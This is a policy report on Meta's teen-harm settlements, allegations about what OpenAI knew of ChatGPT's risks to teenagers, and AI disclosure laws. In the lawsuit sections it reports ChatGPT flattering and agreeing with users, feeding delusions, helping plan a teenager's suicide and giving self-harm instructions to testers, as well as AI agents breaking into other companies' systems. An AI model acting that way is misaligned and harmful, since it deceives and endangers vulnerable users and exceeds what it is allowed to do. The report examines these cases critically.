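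The trial opened on 18 August. Jurors heard from witnesses including two Meta whistleblowers and a psychologist before Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, took the stand on 25 August. The states questioned him about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app, and said he had promoted it in public although few teenagers used it. Mosseri was due back the next morning, but the Daily Journal reports that the judge spent it questioning the lawyers about a settlement, which she approved the same day.

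The settlement ended the case after 34 months. The trial had been expected to run through October, with Zuckerberg among the witnesses. The settlement removed that chance to question him under oath about the research and spared Meta two more months of exhibits. The lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, so their lawyers may still make more documents public.

New Mexico sued Meta separately in December 2023 and took its case to judgment. A jury heard the first part from 2 February to 24 March 2026, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jury awarded $375 million in penalties. The jurors found that Meta had damaged children's mental health and was aware of it, and that the company had hidden its knowledge of the sexual exploitation of children on its apps.

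Then, without a jury, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance. In August he found them "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in New Mexico (Tech Policy Press, 2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, bringing the total to $942 million. PBS (2026) reports that Meta has said it will appeal, and that the new safeguards the judge ordered would apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline.

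The multistate settlement contains no such findings. Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The New Mexico jury's verdict is therefore more informative about whether the company concealed its research, although it concerned sexual exploitation and an appeal court may overturn it.

### What the settlement lets outsiders see

Under the settlement, Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor may examine Meta's staff and systems, its raw data, and its "internal documents and communications" (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

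The auditor has far better access than any outside researcher has had, but only to what it needs to judge whether Meta is carrying out the settlement. It could clearly ask for an internal study of whether teenagers evade the new night-time block. It's less clear that the auditor could ask for a study like Mercury, which tested no safety feature.

The states must apparently keep the full audit reports confidential, and according to JURIST only summaries will be public. Jeff Allen, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents would therefore be unable to judge the data themselves. Some secrecy is defensible because the reports could contain private information about teenagers or details that help people get around the safeguards. But the same arguments could be used to justify a summary too thin to be useful, and the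 public would have no way to tell.

Even so, Swift (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the deal, and New Mexico did not get an equivalent in its court order. Béjar wants an independent measure of the harm young people experience, and repeating the BEEF survey under outside control would come close to that. The auditor will assess whether Meta has installed the new features and how well they work, which may give it grounds to ask for something similar.

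The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reports that Meta will also help establish an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. Requiring consent addresses the privacy objection Meta has raised against wider access. It also limits the research, because users who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. For example, a teenager who hides compulsive use from her parents seems unlikely to sign up if they have to approve. Researchers can correct for differences in age or time spent on the app, but not easily for differences nobody has recorded.

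The settlement also bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists this ban among the main terms, but lists no duty to publish internal studies. Meta could probably cancel another study like Project Mercury and say nothing without breaking the settlement, as long as its silence did not make some other statement about its features misleading.

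Most of the requirements last ten years, according to CyberInsider, but the auditor assesses compliance for only five. After that, the states would have to rely on their own inquiries or on another whistleblower. Only the participating governments and the courts, not private citizens, can enforce the agreement.

### Why the reported totals differ

News reports put Meta's settlement at $17 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. The lower figures cover only the multistate agreement. A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total cost to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta uses the higher total in its announcements, and Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026) gives the company's breakdown.

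| | Guaranteed | Contingent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate settlement | $12.1 billion | about $5 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Meta's total, apparently including Texas | about $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | about $18 billion |

The two maximums differ by about $0.9 billion, but Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* puts the Texas share above $1 billion. Rounding may explain the mismatch, though the published figures don't confirm this.

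Meta owes the contingent part only if its rivals accept similar restrictions on teenagers and make comparable payments. Meta names the rivals as YouTube and TikTok, which together would have to match the $5.3 billion. Bansal and Hendrix, who read the settlement itself, add Snap. They say a rival could meet the condition on restrictions by reaching its own settlement, by being bound by a new law, or by complying voluntarily if someone verifies it.

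The guaranteed part of the multistate deal averages $1.2 billion a year for ten years, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The deal covers every claim in the case, including those about children's data and product design, so nobody can say how much of the money is for claims that Meta kept research from the public.

### What the delay cost

To estimate how many teenagers the delay harmed, one would need to know how much damage the apps do and what parents, legislators and Meta itself would have done with earlier warning. Researchers disagree about the damage, and one can only guess how people would have responded.

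Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations. They present seven lines of evidence, arranged like a civil court case. Scientific American, however, notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it at all. That comparison doesn't prove the apps help, since teenagers with more friends may also have more reason to go online. Judge Biedscheid's finding doesn't resolve the argument, because he was deciding a legal claim about one state on the evidence before him, and calling the platforms a significant contributing cause doesn't establish how much they contributed.

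If the average effect is small, publishing Mercury in 2020 might have changed few teenagers' health, but it would still have changed the debate. When Zuckerberg told senators in January 2024 that science had not shown a causal link, nobody on the committee could ask him about Mercury, which became public 22 months later. Independent researchers also lost about five to six years in which they could have criticised the study's method, as Meta itself did, and repeated the study with a better one.

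The 28-month delay in releasing the BEEF survey is easier to count as a loss, because the case doesn't depend on the dispute over averages. An unwanted sexual advance to a 13-year-old is a harm whether or not it affects her later mood. Teenagers can misremember a week or misread a question, so the survey's results may be somewhat too high or too low. But a parent who had known in 2021 how many young teenagers reported such advances could have checked a child's message settings or kept the child off the app.

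The loss seems smaller for Project Daisy, Meta's test of hidden like counts. A long delay in releasing research can do little harm if the remedy it would have prompted is weak. Meta finished the main test in December 2019, and 80 months later the settlement requires it to hide like counts from teenagers by default. But according to Meta's later analysis, hiding them barely reduced negative social comparison, and teenagers who wanted the feature could already switch it on from May 2021.

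The settlement came 59 months after the first leak. If Meta had published the Deep Dive when its researchers finished it, and the states had then moved at the same speed, they would have reached the same settlement in September 2024, 23 months earlier. This is a rough estimate, because the states might not have reacted as strongly to a study that Meta had released itself, with its own explanation. The value of those 23 months to teenagers would also depend on how well default time limits and night-time blocks work, which the auditor has yet to establish.

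## What is known about withheld research at chatbot companies

In Project Mercury, Meta measured harm to its users and did not publish the results. No similar unpublished study of chatbots is publicly known so far. State attorneys general and bereaved families say OpenAI knew that ChatGPT endangered young people, but their evidence comes mainly from former employees, press investigations and the company's own publications. It is therefore still unknown whether OpenAI or its rivals have withheld research on teenagers as Meta did.

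### What OpenAI has published about its users

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI posted on 27 October 2025, gives the most detailed figures. The company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people.

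OpenAI warns that these estimates may change a lot. The conversations its software detects are rare, so even a tiny error rate among all other users can inflate the estimate. Suppose 0.10% of users really discussed suicidal plans, and the software flagged all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users. The estimate would be 0.15%, and a third of the flagged users would be false alarms. The software can also miss people who only hint at their plans, which would make the estimate too low.

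OpenAI also graded ChatGPT's replies in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new version of GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. In difficult conversations about other mental health problems, such as delusions, the new version scored 92% and the previous one 27%. The company stresses that it chose hard cases, so ordinary conversations go wrong much less often. The public learned of the 27% score only when OpenAI had a better version to announce, though OpenAI may not have known the score much sooner, since it describes the tests as new.

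The standard involves judgement. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the work, and those who graded replies agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

The post doesn't break down the 1.2 million people by age, so a parent can't tell how many were teenagers. OpenAI also didn't report what happened to these people afterwards. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicidal plan may have been ill for years, and the conversation may have helped or harmed them. Meta did at least study how its product affected users, though its surveys and experiments were flawed.

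OpenAI has published some research on that question too. In March 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI released the results of an experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. In a companion study, OpenAI used software to analyse more than three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

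Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) cites the MIT result linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness, next to research on teenagers' addiction to chatbots. The complaint makes the result look stronger than it is. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may cause loneliness or result from it.

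The invented company in the halted-study example avoids that problem by capping usage time for randomly chosen teenagers. OpenAI has the users and software to run such an experiment, but nobody outside the company knows whether it has done so. The MIT study counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because the company helped produce and publish a result that its opponents now quote against it.

### What the states say OpenAI knew

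On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They share the same outside lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say the chatbot has encouraged suicide, fed delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also sued over AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

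Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, made the most direct claim that OpenAI knew of ChatGPT's risks. He said the company called ChatGPT safe, "but they knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations" (quoted by Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also claim the harms were foreseeable. This is a weaker claim, because a company can foresee a danger without having studied it. Bernard and Hendrix's summary of the complaints fits the weaker claim better. It says whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had given enough warnings that OpenAI should have been aware of the dangers.

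When Florida filed its earlier complaint, the attorney general's office accused OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In the complaint itself, the state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. The table lists the main allegations about what OpenAI knew.

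| Florida's allegation | Evidence offered | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has known since 2023 that its models may give advice on committing crimes | OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 | Public document |
| OpenAI knows that children under 13 use ChatGPT | "Widespread reporting on this subject" | Inference |
| OpenAI put products and revenue ahead of safety | An email to the board from Jan Leike, who led a safety team, as quoted in *The New Yorker* | Internal document, second-hand |
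| OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, misled colleagues about safety procedures | Memos by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and testimony from former board members | Internal documents and testimony, second-hand |
| OpenAI cut months of safety tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to one week | Press interviews with employees | Insider accounts, second-hand |

The first item weakens the idea that OpenAI concealed the problem, because the company published the warning itself. Florida can still argue that advertisements calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers misled parents who would never read a technical report. But that would be deceptive advertising, which a duty to publish research would do little to prevent.

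The rushed test of GPT-4o is the most serious allegation, but it has little to do with teenagers' wellbeing. Florida says that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before Google released a rival model, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. One employee said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The team that later called the process "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, according to the state. If the account is true, OpenAI was reckless to release a model without finding out enough about it, but that is different from finding that a product harms teenagers and keeping quiet.

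None of the internal material in Florida's complaint is a study of young users. The state relies on outside research to argue that ChatGPT is dangerous for them. Researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. Florida also cites a Florida Atlantic University survey in which 13% of teenagers who used AI chatbots said they had been exposed to suicidal messages.

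In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It was describing an update it had released on 25 April and withdrawn within days. Florida applies the quote to the model that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, used before he killed himself, but Adam died two weeks before the update was released. Earlier versions may also have flattered users, but the admission doesn't establish that.

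A follow-up post in May 2025 is better evidence of what OpenAI knew about that update. In it, the company disclosed that before the release, some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its other tests, including trials with users, looked good. OpenAI had therefore overridden an internal warning, and it disclosed this itself within about a week.

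OpenAI responded to the October lawsuits by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and saying that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that OpenAI gave other investigators a similar defence in June, saying that it estimates users' ages, gives parents controls, refers people in distress to human help, and bans advertisements aimed at children. Both replies describe ChatGPT's current safeguards without addressing what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o.

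### The families' lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. They say ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and helped him plan his suicide. Their strongest evidence that OpenAI knew he was at risk is that, according to their complaint, its moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and rated 23 of them as more than 90% likely to involve it.

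If those figures are right, OpenAI had software that could recognise the danger but failed to use it to stop the conversations. The figures don't show that any employee read the messages. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards, in breach of the terms of use.

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan to improve protection for teenagers and people in crisis. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they reply, because these follow safety rules more consistently. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped speed up the changes, though OpenAI may already have been working on them.

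Later lawsuits are blunter about what the defendants knew, but they rely on much the same evidence as Florida's. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that "Defendants knew their product was dangerous." In support, it cites a departing safety researcher's public criticism of OpenAI and the week-long test of GPT-4o.

In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib sued over his death at 15. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness and was near the top of his class. They allege that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. They accuse OpenAI of "knowingly subjecting real people" to such risks, but their announcement does not mention any internal study.

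The families suing OpenAI may not need proof that it studied the danger and hid the result. Many of their claims are for negligence or a defective product, where a court generally asks whether the company should have foreseen the danger and made the product safer. Such proof would strengthen their case and could increase the damages. Plaintiffs usually find it in discovery, so its absence from the complaints is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

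### The executive who opposed an adult mode

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Altman had announced in October 2025 that the mode would let adults who verified their age have erotic conversations with the chatbot from December, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower protection laws, stress that OpenAI fired the executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies discriminating against him.

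The timing only weakly supports her account. A safety executive's job is to object to risky launches, so a dismissal on almost any date would have followed some objection. Better evidence would include when the discrimination complaint was made, who investigated it, and how OpenAI had treated other staff accused of the same thing, but the company holds most of those records.

Even if she is right about the motive for her dismissal, Sayidali and colleagues mention no study behind her warning, so it's unclear whether OpenAI had research on how an adult mode might affect teenagers who got past the age check. Her dismissal could still discourage others from speaking up, because an employee who knew of a halted study would see that the last prominent critic of a launch lost her job, and would not know which account of the dismissal to believe.

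### What investigators have asked for

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' harmful effects on children and teenagers. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission issued the orders under section 6(b) of its founding law, which lets it demand information for a general study without accusing anyone of an offence.

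An order like this covers material that no outsider can request. If the company in the halted-study example had to describe every test of its chatbot's effects on teenagers, a truthful answer would include the cancelled experiment. But the answer would go to the commission's staff, who must protect confidential business information, and parents might see only a summary combining several companies' answers.

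The orders do not appear to have led to a public report yet. The commission sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their findings 45 months later, in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on chatbots would come out in June 2029.

State investigations may make the documents public before any such report does. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. It demands records on, among other things, how the company keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). A company spokesperson said OpenAI was cooperating, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*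 (2026).

A subpoena lets the states read internal files before they decide whether to sue, so a complaint from this coalition could be better documented than Florida's. If the states instead settle or drop the matter, the files may never become public.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which had allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. What Meta permitted is serious in itself, but the document contained no research on how such conversations affected children.

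### ChatGPT for Teens and the outside tests

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. It bans romantic conversations and any suggestion that the chatbot has personal feelings for the user, according to *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). OpenAI also promised stronger protections, more encouragement to seek help from real people, and more focus on learning.

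Two months later Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, called the product an "unacceptable risk" to teenagers. Its head of AI programmes, Robbie Torney, said the publicity would lead parents to expect a chatbot that told them if their child was in trouble, did not act like a friend, and helped with learning instead of doing the homework. In the group's tests, it failed on all three and behaved much like the older ChatGPT (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Fortune reports that the group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version.

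The tests are good evidence of whether OpenAI has broken a specific promise. If it says that the chatbot will alert a parent and the chatbot doesn't, a few well-designed trials can expose the failure. The tests are weaker evidence of how much harm teenagers suffer, because testers choose what to ask and can't see how often real teenagers have similar conversations. OpenAI can count those conversations, and it could answer the criticism by publishing how often the alerts work and how many teenagers' conversations break its rules. In October 2025 it published the second figure only for adults and teenagers combined.

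The August launch also complicates the states' lawsuits. Fortune notes that all their allegations may predate the launch, while the states reply that the new version may be no safer. OpenAI can still be liable for earlier harm, but a court deciding whether to order changes will want to know how ChatGPT treats teenagers now. Common Sense Media's tests may be more useful evidence of that than what OpenAI's staff wrote in 2024.

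### How far the comparison with social media holds

Florida says OpenAI profits from long conversations, as Meta profits from long sessions on Instagram. It says ChatGPT flatters users and suggests new topics because longer conversations supply training data and persuade people to buy subscriptions. That is plausible, but OpenAI's incentive has been weaker than Meta's because OpenAI has to pay for the computing power behind each reply. A teenager who chats for five hours a day without paying may lose the company money. Advertising strengthens the incentive, because OpenAI can show more advertisements in longer conversations. Its ban on advertisements aimed at children should limit this effect for young users, if the company estimates their ages correctly.

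Social media and chatbot companies both keep their logs private, but chatbot users have a better record of their own use. A ChatGPT user has a transcript that a family can give to a court or a researcher, while an Instagram user can't easily reconstruct everything the app showed her last year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations of Allan Brooks, an adult whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery. According to Florida's complaint, Adler found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

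Individual cases are therefore better documented than they were for Meta, but outsiders know less about users in general. Brooks's transcript doesn't show how common similar experiences are among teenagers. Estimating that would require a representative sample of conversations, preferably matched with surveys like the ones Meta ran but did not publish.

AI companies have also added protections sooner than social media companies did. OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers about four years after launching ChatGPT. Huamani and Ortutay point out that Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and introduced teen accounts in 2024, and they suggest that AI companies are moving faster partly because the public and regulators have watched what happened with social media. Common Sense Media's results are a reason not to give the companies much credit for speed alone, since a safeguard that doesn't work can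 reassure parents without protecting their children.

The benefits of chatbots are also easier to identify. In a Pew survey that Huamani and Ortutay cite, 64% of American teenagers said they had used AI chatbots, most often to look things up or get help with schoolwork, while about 12% had sought emotional support or advice. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that time limits make less sense for a product that also works as a tutor. Total time online is therefore a poor measure of risk for researchers, because it doesn't distinguish an hour of algebra from an hour of talk about death. Only someone who can read or classify the conversations can make that distinction.

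The record on OpenAI may be thin for several reasons. The company may have done little research on teenagers, or found nothing alarming. It may also have alarming results that nobody has leaked, perhaps because its exit agreements discouraged departing staff from criticising it until 2024. The lawsuits so far don't show which explanation is right. The states that sued Meta in 2023 had already seen Haugen's documents, but those suing OpenAI have had no comparable leak.

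Court discovery could now bring out internal research that has not leaked. Nine states have cases against OpenAI in their own courts, and a San Francisco court is handling many of the private lawsuits together. Project Mercury came out about three years into the social media litigation. If the October 2026 cases move at the same speed and don't settle first, OpenAI's files on teenagers would begin to appear in late 2029.

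## Duties to publish research and test results

A disclosure duty could make a company's research public without a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues made the main argument for such duties in California in a June 2025 report to the governor. They based it on older industries that had studied the harm their products did and then misled the public about it.

### The argument from tobacco and oil

Medical researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, yet in 1954 manufacturers funded public statements that stressed how uncertain the science was. They also lobbied against strong warnings, and the first compulsory label, in 1966, carried only the warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to share what they knew. In 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territory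 attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Oil companies acted similarly. In 1968 a report for their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Between 63% and 83% of the global warming forecasts later made by ExxonMobil's researchers were accurate, but the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

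Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a company that profits from a product and alone knows its risks can distort what everyone else believes. They want AI companies to open their risk assessments and research findings to policymakers and outside experts. They don't think disclosure is enough, because tobacco companies kept the public confused long after independent evidence existed. For that reason, they also want outsiders to verify what companies publish. They expect careful companies to benefit, since published and verified safety work helps a company defend itself in court.

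These examples can't show how often companies conceal research, because both industries are known for having done so. Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. But the tobacco case understates the need for disclosure in one respect. Doctors linked smoking to cancer by questioning patients and counting deaths, without seeing company files. Outside researchers can't study a chatbot's effect on teenagers as easily, so a company that withholds its research may hide the harm entirely.

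Developers disclose least about the effects of their models in use, the kind of question the halted study examined. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on openness. The average score was 15% for these effects, compared with 31% for measures to reduce risk and 34% for training data.

### What SB 53 makes companies publish

SB 53 applies as soon as a company starts to train a model above the law's computing threshold. According to the text in AGORA, computing used for later fine-tuning counts too, so a company can reach the threshold by fine-tuning an older model. The heavier duties depend on the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates, so a large company can't avoid them by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. The law doesn't cover a company that only rents another firm's model for its chatbot, regardless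 of how many users the chatbot has, because the company hasn't trained a model.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification. The law sets no minimum level of safety, and because developers must follow whatever they write, they have some reason to keep their commitments vague.

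Every frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a new or substantially modified model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model. The duty applies only when a company makes a model available to others, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report.

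California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The public can't request them because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

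A company may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It does not need an official's approval before redacting.

None of these duties would require the company to disclose the halted study, because they all concern catastrophic risk. The company could even announce that its chatbot was good for teenagers' sleep without breaking SB 53's ban on false statements.

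SB 53 has gaps even for the dangers it was written to address. Suppose a company's researchers found that a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, and managers stopped the test. If the company then released the model, it could not claim that the model lacked this ability. It would also have to summarise the assessments it had made under its framework, but that duty might not cover an informal test outside the framework. If the company kept the model for its own use, it might send the state a confidential summary, but the public would receive nothing.

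### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended act closely follows SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, so a Californian company can't avoid it by having no staff in New York.

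The publication duties differ mainly in the detail they require. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while the amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may affect whether the stricter wording produces fuller documents. The office can issue rules and will publish a yearly report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. It could not use the framework duty to obtain the halted study, because New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk.

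Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law's yearly audits will cover whether a company has followed its framework and published its reports, but not research on teenagers.

In Europe, the regulator receives much more information than the public does. As METR explains, companies that sign the EU code of practice must send the European AI Office their full safety framework. Before putting a model on the market, they must also send a report on its capabilities, how they analysed its risks, and why they consider those risks acceptable. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The rules start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed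 the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show in some other way that it complies with the underlying law.

The halted study might fall under the code's category of "harmful manipulation", but the fit is poor. The category covers strategically distorting what people believe or do, on a large scale or among important decision-makers. A chatbot that keeps teenagers awake because they enjoy it isn't doing that. The category would fit better if the researchers had found that the model flattered teenagers to stop them leaving. Even then, the finding would go to the AI Office, and parents might never see it.

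### Bills on children and chatbots

Two state bills from early 2026 would have added child-protection plans to duties like California's. Republican Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, and Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, or SB 3261. Both would have required companies to publish a plan for assessing and reducing risks to minors. Whenever a company used a new or substantially changed model in a chatbot, it would also have had to publish summaries of the assessments it had made under the plan.

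U.S. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *SAFE KIDS Act* in 2026. The bill would require chatbot providers to assess risks to children before launch, before releasing any materially different version or feature, and every year.

| | Utah HB 286 | Illinois SB 3261 | SAFE KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers whose chatbot has at least 1 million monthly users | Providers of chatbots that size with revenue of at least $25 million, whoever trained the model | Anyone offering a general-purpose chatbot to US users |
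| Harm to minors | Death, injury or severe emotional distress | Death, injury or severe emotional distress | Includes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, depression and anxiety disorders |
| What companies publish | Plan; summaries of risk assessments and results | Plan; summaries of all risk assessments and results | Policy naming any risk the assessment identifies; summary of a yearly audit |
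| Status | Set aside in the House without a final vote | No recorded vote; last listed action 15 May 2026 | Introduced in the Senate; not law |

Utah's bill failed after the White House intervened. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had sent a letter to the state senate's Republican majority leader. The letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but gave no legal reason. Days later, the state House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The speaker said lawmakers would continue to study it.

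The Illinois bill had eleven co-sponsors, including a Republican, but PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) lists no roll-call vote. In the last action recorded by FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026), the Senate moved a committee deadline to 22 May. In July the state enacted SB 315, which has no child-protection plan.

Either bill would have come closer than SB 53 to covering the halted study, but the company would still have had several ways to avoid its requirements. It could say the experiment was product research, not an assessment under the plan. It could also rely on the definition of risk, which in both bills covers only chatbot conduct that would be intentional or reckless if a person did it. A friend who chats with a teenager until two in the morning isn't usually reckless, and the halted study measured time spent, not what the chatbot said.

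The company would have had more trouble with the rules against misleading statements. SB 53 bans such statements about catastrophic risk, while the Utah and Illinois bills also ban misleading omissions and cover risks to children. A company that published a reassuring summary and left out the experiment might have broken the ban on omissions.

Critics also object to the definitions in such bills. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and criticized many for relying on "nebulous" ideas of harm. The term "severe emotional distress" is open to that criticism. Vague wording makes compliance harder for a careful company, and a careless one can more easily decide that an awkward finding doesn't count.

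The SAFE KIDS Act handles the halted study best. The yearly assessment must take account of "empirical data from actual use", which includes an experiment on several thousand teenagers. If the experiment pointed to a foreseeable risk of self-harm, the provider would have to name that risk in its public policy and update the policy as it found new risks. Parents would learn that heavy use might be dangerous, but the bill requires companies to disclose only the risks and not the studies behind them, so parents might not learn that the company had run an experiment, how large the effect was, or that managers had stopped it.

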